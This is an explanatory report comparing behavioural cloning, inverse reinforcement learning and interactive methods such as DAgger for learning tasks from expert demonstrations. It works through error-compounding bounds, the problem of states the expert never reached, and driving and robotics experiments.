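# Apprenticeship learning versus imitation learning: inferring an expert's reward, copying an expert's actions, and recovering in states the expert never reached

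## Background: learning a task from recordings of an expert

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine learns a task from recordings of an expert. The expert is usually a person but can be an existing program. Engineers have used the approach to steer vans, fly model helicopters and choose footholds for four-legged robots. The machine can use the recordings in two main ways. It can learn which action the expert took in each situation and copy it. Or it can infer a reward, a numerical score under which the expert's behaviour rates highly, and then search for behaviour that scores about as well. A further approach keeps the expert available during training to say what the machine should have done in situations its own actions led to.

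Any of these approaches can work when the task resembles the recordings. They differ in how they handle situations that the recordings don't cover, and especially in how a machine returns to familiar situations after a mistake.

### The basic terms

The *state* is everything about the present moment that affects what happens next. For a learner driver on a motorway, it includes the car's lane and speed and the positions of the cars around it. An *action* is what the driver does in that state, such as braking or steering left. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *dynamics* are the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to each possible next state. A small turn of the wheel has a nearly certain outcome on a dry road but many possible outcomes on ice. The usual mathematical model, the Markov decision process, assumes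 that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters, such as a car last seen entering the blind spot.

A *reward* is a number attached to each state, or to each state and action: strongly negative for a collision, say, and slightly positive for keeping to the right-hand lane. Driving well means collecting a large total. Because a drive may have no fixed end, researchers often shrink later rewards by a *discount* factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and define the value of a policy π as

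V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

Here s₀, s₁ and s₂ are successive states, R is the reward, and E is an average over the randomness in the dynamics and the policy. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a collision ten seconds from now counts for about 37 per cent as much as a collision now. If the task has a fixed length, the number of steps is its *horizon*, and researchers often leave out the discount.

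A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from one drive, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory produced by the expert. *Occupancy* is how often a policy visits each state, or each pair of state and action. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) built a small motorway simulator in which the car moves at a fixed 25 metres a second, faster than the traffic, and has five actions: steer to one of three lanes, or leave the road on the left or the right. One of them drove it for two minutes at ten samples a second, which gave a trajectory of 1,200 states. The share of time the car spends in each lane or off the road is a coarse measure of occupancy. In a demonstration of careful driving, it spent about 60 per cent of the time in the right lane, 20 per cent in the middle, 13 per cent in the left, and 7 per cent off the road to the right,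 because it could not slow down and sometimes had to swerve.

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the value of a policy as a sum of occupancy times reward. Two policies with the same occupancy over states and actions therefore earn the same total under any reward. Several later methods use this fact by trying to match the expert's occupancy without identifying the expert's true reward.

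### Why anyone learns from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves its policy by trial and error against a given reward, can already handle tasks of this kind, but specifying the reward is hard. Abbeel and Ng list some of the things a driver trades off: a safe following distance, the kerb, pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each. Although both could drive competently, they did not believe they could specify those weights with confidence. The reward is easy to state in English (they suggest "personal happiness"), but an algorithm needs it as a function of lanes and distances. In practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right, whereas people teach a young adult to drive by demonstrating.

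A plausible reward can leave out part of the task. In an example from Arora and Doshi, a car has to merge into a congested motorway, and a designer might give +1 for any action that brings its speed closer to that of the neighbouring car, and −1 for the opposite. This reward covers speed matching but leaves out the gaps to the cars in front and behind, each of which needs more tuning. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a machine may also collect a badly chosen reward in ways its designer would never have wanted. Trial and error with a real vehicle can be expensive or dangerous.

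Another, older argument for using recordings is that an observer can record some skills much more easily than the expert can describe them. Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja* ("Behavioural cloning with machine learning methods"), observe that the operator of a fast-moving system is unaware of many of his own reactions and can explain only some of the others.

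Demonstrations can help even when a task has a clear score. Go has an unambiguous score, yet the program AlphaGo first learned from records of human play and then improved by reinforcement learning. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) explain that demonstrations reduce the exploration needed because the expert has already found the promising region. But Gammelli and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be the better choice when a good simulator makes practice easy or when the expert is inconsistent.

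Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour, usually with the dynamics given as well, and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour good. Many rewards fit any set of demonstrations, so each method needs a further rule for choosing among them.

### The names and their history

The practice of copying a controller's actions is older than the name "behavioural cloning". Osa and colleagues count work by Widrow and Smith (1964) and by Chambers and Michie (1969) as early examples. According to Urbančič and Bratko, Donald Michie proposed the method as a way of capturing operators' skill and gave it its name. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the basic method, in which a learning program takes a log of a skilled human operator's performance and produces rules that map the current state to an action. These rules do not represent a goal. The term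 "inverse reinforcement learning" dates from a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell, though control theorists had studied a close relative, inverse optimal control, since the 1960s.

The meaning of "apprenticeship learning" has been less settled. Abbeel and Ng used it for the whole task of learning from an expert, and gave "learning by watching", "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstration" as other names for it. Their usage includes programs that directly mimic the expert, as they noted most existing methods did. Their paper introduced learning through an inferred reward, the approach named in the second half of its title.

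Later authors differ on whether "imitation learning" and "apprenticeship learning" mean the same thing. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues open *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* by treating the two terms as synonyms, and many other texts do the same. Gammelli and colleagues use "imitation learning" as the umbrella term, with behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning as its two main strategies, and reserve "apprenticeship learning" for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

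This report also uses "imitation learning" as the umbrella term. It uses "apprenticeship learning" more narrowly, to mean inferring a reward and then planning or practising against it to learn a policy that performs about as well as the expert. This definition covers more than the 2004 algorithm but excludes direct copying. It also differs from inverse reinforcement learning proper, which ends once it has a reward. Someone might want only the reward, for instance to predict which route a taxi driver will take, an early application that Arora and Doshi mention. Apprenticeship learning uses the reward only to find a policy, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee of near-expert performance holds even when the inferred reward is wrong.

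### What each approach needs

These approaches differ largely in what they assume the learner can use. Rajaraman and colleagues separate three cases. The learner may have only N recorded drives. It may have the recordings and exact knowledge of the dynamics. Or it may start with no recordings, but drive N times itself and request the expert's action in any state it reaches.

In another common arrangement, the learner has recordings and may also practise, seeing where each action leads but receiving no reward. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this for adversarial imitation learning, a family of methods in which a second model learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and the learner uses that model's output as its reward. Practising gives the learner information about the dynamics that the recordings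 may lack.

| Approach | Recorded demonstrations | Practice in the environment | Known dynamics | An expert who can answer questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Yes | No | No | No |
| Apprenticeship learning with a planner | Yes | No, if the dynamics are accurate | Yes | No |
| Apprenticeship learning by practice, including adversarial methods | Yes | Yes, without a given reward | No | No |
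| Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes | Usually, to begin with | Yes | No | Yes, during training |

Behavioural cloning has the fewest requirements. A company can train a clone from stored driving logs without driving a car. By contrast, Arora and Doshi note that most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume the learner knows the dynamics. These methods also typically solve a full planning problem each time they revise their estimate of the reward.

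A learner that practises instead of relying on known dynamics faces much the same exploration problem as in ordinary reinforcement learning. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that in the worst case it has to try every path to find the only one that earns a reward. Efficient algorithms avoid this by restarting the learner from states in the expert's demonstrations. This is easy in a simulator, but on physical systems Osa and colleagues consider it too costly or even infeasible in most cases. For example, nobody can put a real car back halfway round a bend at full speed. Questioning the expert, meanwhile, takes up the expert's time and requires a half-trained learner to drive.

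### States that no demonstration contains

An unobserved state is one that appears in no demonstration. The learner may see such a state clearly through its cameras, but it has no record of the expert acting there.

Some states go unobserved by chance. Motorway traffic, for example, comes in more combinations than anyone could practically record. More demonstrations leave fewer states unobserved. Rajaraman and colleagues showed that, for a task with |S| states and N demonstrations, the chance that at any given step the expert is in a state that no demonstration shows at that step is on average at most about |S|/N. With 1,000 states, going from 10,000 demonstrations to 100,000 lowers this bound from roughly 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

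Other states go unobserved because the expert is good. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described this problem for ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a converted van from a few minutes of watching a person drive. The person keeps to the centre of the road, so the network never receives an image of the van out of line, paired with the steering that would straighten it. It needs such examples because it will sometimes stray when it drives for itself. More recordings of the same driver do little to help here, because they still leave out the states the driver never enters. The problem is worse with a more skilled driver, who drifts less and so demonstrates fewer corrections.

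Pomerleau used software to generate the missing examples. For each camera image, it produced 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. A simple steering model then calculated, for each altered image, the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been heading for. The network did learn to recover, but all its examples of recovery were calculated rather than demonstrated by the driver.

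Experts sometimes make mistakes, so their logs contain a few recoveries, but training may discard them. Bain and Sammut found that the logs of human pilots in a flight simulator contained corrections after moments of inattention, and that the learning program apparently pruned away the effects of these inconsistent examples, leaving an autopilot that flew very smoothly. The pruning probably also removed some of the rare evidence about recovery. The same paper reports that a clone can fail entirely in a situation outside the range of its training data.

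None of this would matter much if the learner met only the states the expert met. In ordinary supervised learning, such as labelling photographs, a wrong answer has no effect on the next photograph. But when the learner is driving a car, a wrong action changes what it sees next. As a result, the states the learner reaches differ from those in the training data, which researchers call *covariate shift*. This can cause *compounding error*, in which one mistake takes the learner to an unfamiliar state where further mistakes are more likely.

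A clone still produces some action in an unobserved state. The simplest copying method in Abbeel and Ng's experiments chose actions at random wherever it had not seen the expert. Rajaraman and colleagues reason that a learner with no information about such a state can do little better than act arbitrarily, but their analysis treats each state as unrelated to every other. Real states resemble one another, and a neural network extrapolates from the ones in its training data. A car half a metre off centre looks much like a car on centre, but the right steering for the centred car may not suit the other.

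Those who favour copying try to do it accurately and from enough data that the learner stays among states the expert visited and seldom has to recover. Those who favour asking the expert expect the learner to make mistakes, so they let it make them during training and ask the expert what to do in the states those mistakes lead to. Apprenticeship learning relies on the hope that a reward inferred from good driving still applies off the expert's path, so that a learner that knows the dynamics, or can practise, will work out how to get back.

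## The case for copying the expert's actions

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as a prediction problem: given a state, predict the expert's action. With n demonstrations of H steps each, the usual objective is to find the policy π that maximises

Σᵢ Σₜ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)

Here sᵢₜ and aᵢₜ are the state and action at step t of demonstration i, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. The negative of this sum is the *log loss*. A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss at that step, and one that gives it a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. When the action is continuous, such as a steering angle, engineers often have the model predict the centre of a bell curve of fixed width. Maximising the sum is then equivalent to minimising the squared error of the predicted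 angle.

A learner that maximises the same sum also fits the distribution of entire trajectories, even though it has no model of the dynamics. This is because the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probability of its first state, the policy's probability for each action, and the dynamics' probability for each next state, and only the policy's factors depend on π.

### Why engineers prefer it

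Cloning needs no reward and no exploration. Training is stable because the examples and the right answers stay fixed, whereas in adversarial imitation learning the reward changes every time the learner improves. An engineer can follow progress without running the robot, by checking predictions on demonstrations held back from training. Any advance in supervised learning also applies directly to cloning. Developers of language models use the same objective when they train a model to predict the next token of human text. In robotics, *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that connect a pretrained vision and language model to a robot's actions. Their sources of experience include demonstrations from many different robots.

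To teach ALVINN to recover from errors, Pomerleau trained it on computed images of the van off course, which kept the whole problem within supervised learning. The method required knowing how the camera's view shifts when the van moves sideways and how the van responds to the steering wheel. Both are simple to work out for a van on a road, but much harder for a robot hand among loose objects.

### How one mistake can cost the rest of the task

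The classic objection to cloning starts from covariate shift. The learner's actions change the state of the world, and *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that they can also enter its next input directly, when that input includes the learner's own previous action. Either way, a low error rate on the expert's states does not guarantee a low error rate on the learner's.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) quantified this concern with a bound in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state. Let εₜ be the probability that the clone would choose a different action from the expert in the state the expert reaches at step t, and let ε be the average of εₜ over the H steps. One derivation of their bound follows.

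1. Start the clone and the expert in the same state, with the same luck in the dynamics. Until their first disagreement they pass through the same states, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is at most εₜ.
2. After a disagreement the clone may be in a state the expert never visits, where the training error gives no information about it. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, including the present one, while the expert would have paid nothing. The loss is then H − t + 1.
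3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most Σₜ εₜ(H − t + 1). Since H − t + 1 is never more than H, this is at most H Σₜ εₜ, which equals εH².

Suppose a drive lasts 100 seconds with ten decisions a second, so H is 1,000, and the clone errs once in 10,000 decisions, so ε is 0.0001. If each mistake spoiled only the step on which it happened, the expected number of spoiled steps would be εH, or 0.1. The bound allows 100. When mistakes are equally likely at every step, the more exact sum in step 3 gives about 50.

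The growth is quadratic because the first mistake can happen at any of H steps, and up to H steps can be lost after it. Without the second factor of H, the growth is linear. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) adapts the proof to tasks where only the final step counts, such as picking up an object, and obtains a loss proportional to εH.

The bound is tight, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain. They give the clone's cost in Ross and Bagnell's example as

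(1 − εH) J* + εH²

where J* is the expert's cost. A simple fork in the road produces this formula. At the first step the driver chooses between two roads and can never change over. The right road leads to the expert's usual cost and the wrong one costs 1 at every step. Suppose the clone takes the wrong road with probability 0.1, copies the expert perfectly everywhere else, and drives for 100 steps. Averaged over the expert's 100 states, its error rate is only 0.001. But one drive in ten costs 100, so the expected extra cost for a faultless expert is 10, which is exactly εH². *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) uses a fork of the same kind, with one starting state and two states that nobody can leave, to show that the corresponding bound for discounted rewards is tight too.

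Ross and colleagues also cite an earlier example from sequence prediction, by Kääriäinen (2006), in which mistakes are reversible. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes fits a sequence of two symbols where each symbol determines the next. A wrong prediction flips the sequence, and everything afterwards is wrong until a second error flips it back. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 100 predictions, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, compared with the one expected if errors did not affect later predictions.

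How much Ross and Bagnell's example counts against cloning depends on where the error rate comes from. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a cloning algorithm matches the expert on this example after a single demonstration, because the demonstration records the expert's choice at the fork. The example shows that a small error rate can lead to poor performance, but not that a sensible learner with a reasonable amount of data will make its errors where they do the most harm.

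Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, for tasks with |S| unrelated states and N demonstrations, any algorithm falls short of the expert by order |S|H²/N on some task. Cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic. The limit also applies to a learner that can query the expert during N episodes of its own. Cloning's shortfall can therefore grow quadratically with H in this setting, but no method that relies only on the expert's demonstrations or answers can avoid that growth in the worst case.

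### Counting whole demonstrations

Ross and Bagnell take the error rate as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead analyze how well a clone will do after n demonstrations, and their result is much more favorable to cloning. The main step in their analysis is to treat a whole trajectory as one example.

A simple case shows the argument. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set Π of deterministic policies, that the expert's own policy is in the set (the realisable case), and that each policy applies the same rule at every step. Consider a policy that would depart from the expert at least once on a fraction p of the expert's drives. It matches all n recorded drives from beginning to end with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−pn). The chance that any policy this bad, out of the whole set, survives the comparison is at most |Π| exp(−pn).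 If the learner accepts a small risk δ of bad luck, a policy that fits all the recordings will therefore depart from the expert on a new drive with probability at most

p = log(|Π|/δ) / n

If the total reward for the task lies between 0 and R, departing from the expert's actions can reduce the reward by at most R. The clone therefore falls short of the expert by at most R log(|Π|/δ)/n, a bound in which the horizon H does not appear.

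With a million candidate policies and δ at 1 per cent, the logarithm is about 18.4. After 1,000 demonstrations, the clone departs from the expert on at most 1.8 per cent of drives, whether a drive lasts 100 steps or 10,000. For a drive of 1,000 steps, each with a reward of up to 1, the expected loss is at most about 18. The older analysis uses the same recordings to bound the average error per step by the same 1.8 per cent, then multiplies by H². The resulting bound of more than 18,000 is useless because the loss cannot exceed 1,000.

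The older bound is correct but discards information. A long demonstration tests a candidate policy at every step. If a policy errs on one step in a thousand, a few drives of several thousand steps each will almost certainly include a step where it errs, and the learner can reject it. Longer tasks create more chances to fail, but they also provide more evidence per demonstration. These two effects cancel when the same rule applies at every step.

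Neural network policies output probabilities, and there are infinitely many of them, so the general proof needs more than a count of exact matches. Foster and colleagues use the log loss, which measures the fit to entire trajectories. A policy with a low enough log loss produces a distribution of trajectories close to the expert's. They measure closeness by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities in two distributions. For a deterministic expert, the policy's reward falls short of the expert's by at most a constant times R times the square of this distance. A measure of the richness of the policy class replaces the count |Π|. The guarantee is weaker when the expert's choices vary from run to run, because the leading term then shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n and grows with the variability of the expert's total reward.

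The table shows how the guarantee depends on the horizon for a deterministic expert. C is the logarithm in the formula above, and C₁ is the same quantity when the learner must choose a rule for a single step.

| Reward | One shared rule, errors counted per step | One shared rule, whole trajectories | A separate rule for every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 for the whole task | HC/n | C/n | HC₁/n |
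| Up to 1 at every step | H²C/n | HC/n | H²C₁/n |

The last column shows why this result is consistent with the limit that Rajaraman and colleagues proved. In their setting the expert may follow a different rule at each step, so a demonstration of step 5 doesn't help the learner with step 6. The learner has H separate problems to solve, so C becomes H times C₁ and the quadratic growth returns. Most real controllers are closer to the shared case, where the same rule applies at every step. A driver rounds the tenth bend by much the same rule as the first, and one set of network parameters handles both.

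Foster and colleagues also compared cloning with interactive methods such as DAgger, in which the expert gives the right action for states the learner reaches by itself. The standard guarantee for these methods grows linearly with the horizon when the expert can recover from a wrong action while losing little reward. Cloning with the log loss now has a linear guarantee that does not depend on this condition. They also proved that, without extra assumptions about the policy class, no interactive method can improve on this rate, even in well-behaved environments.

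That equality is about the worst case over many tasks, so questions can still help a great deal on particular tasks. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) constructs one such task, with N₁ states from which the driver can still recover and a permanent failure state. A clone needs on the order of H × N₁ expert trajectories just to have an even chance of coming within H/2 of the expert's performance.

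Experiments in simulation fit the more favourable theory. Foster and colleagues trained clones on tasks of different lengths in Walker2d, a simulation of a two-legged walker, and BeamRider, an Atari shooting game. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning. For a given number of demonstrations, the clone's shortfall stayed roughly the same in Walker2d as the horizon grew. In BeamRider the shortfall fell, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples to learn from. Neither task showed any sign of quadratic growth. These conditions favour cloning, though, because the expert is itself a neural network that chooses its actions from the same inputs as the learner, so another network can probably represent its policy very closely.

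### When the learner cannot match the expert

A human driver may react to a sound that the car's microphones miss, or remember a cyclist who has since passed out of view, so the learner's class of policies may contain nothing that matches the expert exactly. Suppose the best policy in the class errs at a rate of ε₀ on the expert's states. More demonstrations will not lower that rate. Each added step is another chance to depart from the expert, so a departure becomes likely over a long enough task, and the worst-case performance gap is again of order ε₀H². The trajectory-level argument does not apply because it begins by discarding every policy that disagrees with the recordings, and here that would rule out all of them. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* starts from this quadratic compounding to argue for interactive methods.

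The disagreement between the two positions is therefore partly about how close real tasks come to being realisable. Large networks make it easier to represent a complicated rule, which favours cloning, but they don't supply information that the expert had and the recordings lack.

Faulty demonstrations are a separate problem. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) observes that a clone that reproduces the recorded behaviour perfectly may still do badly, because the recordings may not fully reflect what the expert intended. The guarantees above all compare the clone with the expert as recorded. If the recorded driver clips the kerb on one bend in fifty, a perfect clone will clip it just as often and still have zero loss by the measure used in these theorems.

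### Continuous actions

The argument about whole demonstrations also assumes that the clone can match the expert's actions exactly, since it is based on the number of drives on which the two agree at every step. Counting exact matches makes sense when the action is a chess move or a button press. But if the expert turns the wheel by 2 degrees and the clone turns it by 2.0001, that counts as a disagreement.

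Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider learning a smooth function on the interval from 0 to 1 from n exact samples. A learner can get within about 1/n of the function on average, but in the worst case it will almost never hit the exact value at a new point. If any mismatch counts as an error, its error rate then stays at 100 per cent however large n becomes. For a deterministic expert with continuous actions, the bounds of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues therefore both allow the maximum possible loss. An engineer could round the actions to a grid, but the rounding errors can compound.

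Simchowitz and colleagues studied systems in which one would expect small errors to have small effects, so that a slightly inaccurate clone stays near the expert's path. These systems are *exponentially stable*, which means that the effect of a disturbance shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step, apart from a fixed initial multiplier. This must hold both when the system runs without any control and when the expert is controlling it. The expert and the dynamics are also deterministic and smooth.

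They proved that it need not. For a certain family of these problems, supervised learning can achieve an average error of order εₙ on the expert's states, and this error falls steadily as the number of demonstrations n rises. But any learner that returns a smooth policy whose randomness, if it has any, is the same in every state must on some problem in the family suffer an error of at least a constant times

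1.05^H × εₙ

when it acts for itself, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. After 100 steps the multiplier is about 130, and after 200 it is about 17,000. Where the training error is proportional to 1/n, the learner would need twice as many demonstrations for roughly every 14 steps added to the task.

The proof involves two possible worlds, which can be pictured as two vans that respond differently to the wheel. Each has a driver whose small corrections suit that van but would make the other swerve more and more. The recordings contain too little information to tell which van is which. Both vans settle down by themselves, so a learner that left the wheel alone would be safe in either, but it would not be imitating the driver. A learner that imitates the driver closely enough to match the recordings will destabilise at least one of the two vans, and tiny errors will then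 compound.

In the version Simchowitz and colleagues tested in simulation, the expert never strays in one particular direction, so the recordings show neither such a deviation nor the expert's response to it. ALVINN had the same difficulty with a driver who kept to the centre of the road. In the simulation, a standard clone trained on squared error drifted badly. Random actions, or no action, gave larger errors at first, but these did not build up, and over the whole run both did better than every learned policy.

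This lower bound applies to any method that learns only from the recordings, not just cloning. Simchowitz and colleagues note that this includes inverse reinforcement learning without further practice. Inferring a reward does not help a learner that cannot find out which van it is driving. Knowing the dynamics does help, because the learner could then restrict itself to policies that keep the real system stable, although the search might take a great deal of computation. If a learned policy keeps the system stable, its error in use is at most a constant multiple of its training error, however long the task.

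Some other remedies are already common in robotics. In *action chunking*, the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them out before looking at the state again. A *diffusion policy* produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it in stages, so its randomness can differ from state to state. In the experiments, a diffusion policy drifted less than the standard clone, and executing its actions in chunks of four or eight reduced the drift further. Chunking probably helps here because the system settles by itself while the learner isn't reacting to its own errors. Engineers usually justify these techniques by saying that different demonstrators solve a task in different ways and a policy must be able to represent them all. The expert studied by Simchowitz and colleagues has only one way of acting, so their results offer a further justification. They also show that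 randomness alone does not fully solve the problem. Over a broad class of smooth random policies, the error in use either grows exponentially or falls more slowly with added data than the training error does.

If the system is unstable without control, as a helicopter or a balancing robot is, the error grows exponentially in the worst case for every method that learns only from recordings, whatever form its policy takes.

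Ordinary cloning has only limited compounding error if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the expert's usual path. This holds even in systems that would be unstable without the expert. It gives a theoretical reason for Pomerleau's altered camera images, which spread the training data sideways across the road. It also implies that a clone can learn better from a demonstrator who is somewhat unsteady, or whom an experimenter deliberately disturbs, than from a flawless one.

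Walker2d also has continuous actions, yet the clone's shortfall there did not grow with the horizon. This is compatible with the lower bound, because Simchowitz and colleagues prove that hard problems exist, including among systems that look easy, but do not say how common they are. A walking robot that sways a little on every step may provide enough spread without anyone planning it. The lower bound does rule out a general guarantee, of the kind that holds for discrete actions and a shared rule, that with enough demonstrations a clone's shortfall will grow only in proportion to the length of the task.

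### Cloned robots away from their data

In recent work, robotics researchers mostly accept that clones fail outside the demonstration data, and they look for ways to reduce these failures while keeping the convenience of cloning. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) adds a training requirement that the gap between the robot's current state and the demonstrated states should shrink over time, so the clone tends to return to those states. This addresses the stability problem directly, provided the robot can reach the demonstrated states from wherever it has ended up.

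In *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026) trace much of the trouble with cloning to how a network predicts actions for states between the recorded examples. Cloning penalises errors only at the recorded states. Where recordings are sparse, the objective does not prevent the predicted action from changing sharply between neighbouring states, and a robot that has drifted slightly off course is likely to be in such a region.

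While the robot is acting, their method searches the demonstrations for the recorded states most similar to each new state. For each match, a network takes the recorded state, the action the expert took there, and the difference between that state and the present one, and proposes an action. The method then combines the proposals into one action. If a van were half a metre off centre, the method would look up the closest recorded views and adjust the expert's steering for the displacement. On simulated control and manipulation tasks, some with camera images as input, the method performed 15 to 46 per cent better than standard cloning.

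Since both methods learned from the same demonstrations, the improvement shows that part of the failure comes from poor use of the recordings rather than gaps in them. A clone can do better near its data without a reward, practice or further help from the expert. But the method smooths and adjusts what the expert did in similar states, so it works less well the further the robot gets from the recorded states.

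Physical robots do end up in states the expert never reached. Gao and colleagues list recovery among the field's open challenges, because a failed attempt can leave a robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue. They also warn that a skill may fail when the task, the surroundings or the robot's body changes. For example, a robot may recognise a new cup without being able to grip it. In their running example, a robot has to find a cup, wash it and put it in its place, but its gripper closes and misses the cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late, and each of these problems needs a different correction. If the people who recorded the demonstrations always picked the cup up at the first attempt, a policy trained to copy them has no examples of these corrections.

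## The case for asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

An engineer can get the missing examples of recovery by asking the expert what to do after the learner makes a mistake. Ross and colleagues introduced the standard method, DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which needs a supervised learning method, an environment to practise in and an expert who will answer questions.

### How DAgger works

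1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions, as in behavioural cloning.
2. The learner performs the task with its current policy. It makes mistakes and reaches states that the recordings lack.
3. The expert gives the action it would have taken in each state the learner reached.
4. The engineer adds these states and answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
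5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a number of rounds, the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

In step 2, the expert may also take a share β of the actions. Usually β starts at 1, so the first round is plain demonstration, and then falls towards zero. This helps because early policies are poor and, acting alone, can fill the data with states that a better policy would never reach.

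Ross and colleagues tried the method on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a person steered a kart around a track floating in space, and the learner learned to predict the steering from a shrunken image of the screen. A clone kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it trained on, because the laps were nearly identical and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 images per round, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

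In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so a clone that ended up pressed against one had no example to follow and often stayed there. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the expert then labelled those frames, and later policies learned to get free.

The gain was smaller when the task was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using each guess to help with the next. DAgger got 85.5 per cent of letters right, against 83.6 per cent for ordinary supervised training. Earlier guesses are only a small part of the input, so a mistake probably doesn't make the next input much less familiar.

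### Recoverability and the guarantee

Let J(π) be the expected total cost of a policy π over H steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and let π* be the expert. Ross and colleagues proved that

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uHε

Here ε is the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert in the states *the learner* reaches, whereas the quadratic bound for cloning uses the error rate in the states the expert reaches. The number u, which measures *recoverability*, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

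The proof considers runs in which the learner drives for the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. The expected cost goes from the expert's at t = 0 to the learner's at t = H. Raising t by one changes only who acts at a single step. The two disagree there with some probability, and a disagreement adds at most u to the cost, because the expert drives the remaining steps in either case. Over all H changes, the added cost is at most uHε.

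For a drive of 1,000 steps with one error in 10,000 decisions, the quadratic bound on extra cost is 100. If the expert can always recover from an error at a cost of 5, the new bound is 0.5. But suppose the learner reaches a fork and takes a wrong road that costs 1 at every later step and that even the expert can't leave. Then u is as large as H, the bound returns to 100, and asking what the expert would do on that road doesn't help.

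The formula requires a low error rate in the learner's own states, and those states change whenever the policy changes. Ross and colleagues handled this with a result from online learning, the study of predictors that face a new test each round. In DAgger, the test in round i is the average loss ℓᵢ on the states that the current policy πᵢ reaches. For suitable loss functions, a learner that always picks the best fit to all the data so far satisfies

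(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ ε_N + γ_N

where ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy chosen with hindsight, and γ_N shrinks to zero as the number of rounds N grows. The best of the N policies can't be worse than their average, so at least one has a loss of at most ε_N + γ_N in the states it reaches itself. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, one of the policies costs at most J(π*) + uHε_N plus a constant. With u at 5 and 1,000 steps, that means thousands of rounds, far more than the kart needed.

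The result is useful only if both ε_N and u are small. For ε_N to be small, a single policy must agree with the expert across all the collected data, including the states the learner reached by mistake. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning is already linear in H when the learner can represent the expert exactly, so the theoretical case for asking the expert is strongest when the learner can't. Then ε_N never reaches zero, but as long as u stays small, the loss grows in proportion to H instead of H².

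### When the expert is a person

In the purest form of DAgger, a person turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car while the learner drives. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that this makes the person's answers less reliable, because people steer by watching how the car responds. If a coin toss at every step decides whether the car follows the person or the learner, the wheel seems to the person to respond late, and a driver who senses this may overcorrect. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that people also act partly from memory, so an expert may give different answers in the same state on two occasions.

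In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the learner drives until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes over completely, steers back to safety and returns control. The system records the person's actions only during these recoveries.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car weaving between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. They first trained a clone on 10,000 of the expert's actions, then let each method collect about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than cloning or DAgger. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner had more control, and they suspect that the driver's answers had deteriorated. In tests with a real car and simulated obstacles, the clone left the road six times over the first 5,000 samples and DAgger once, and each had one collision. HG-DAgger never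 left the road or collided. They caution that this is too little driving to be conclusive.

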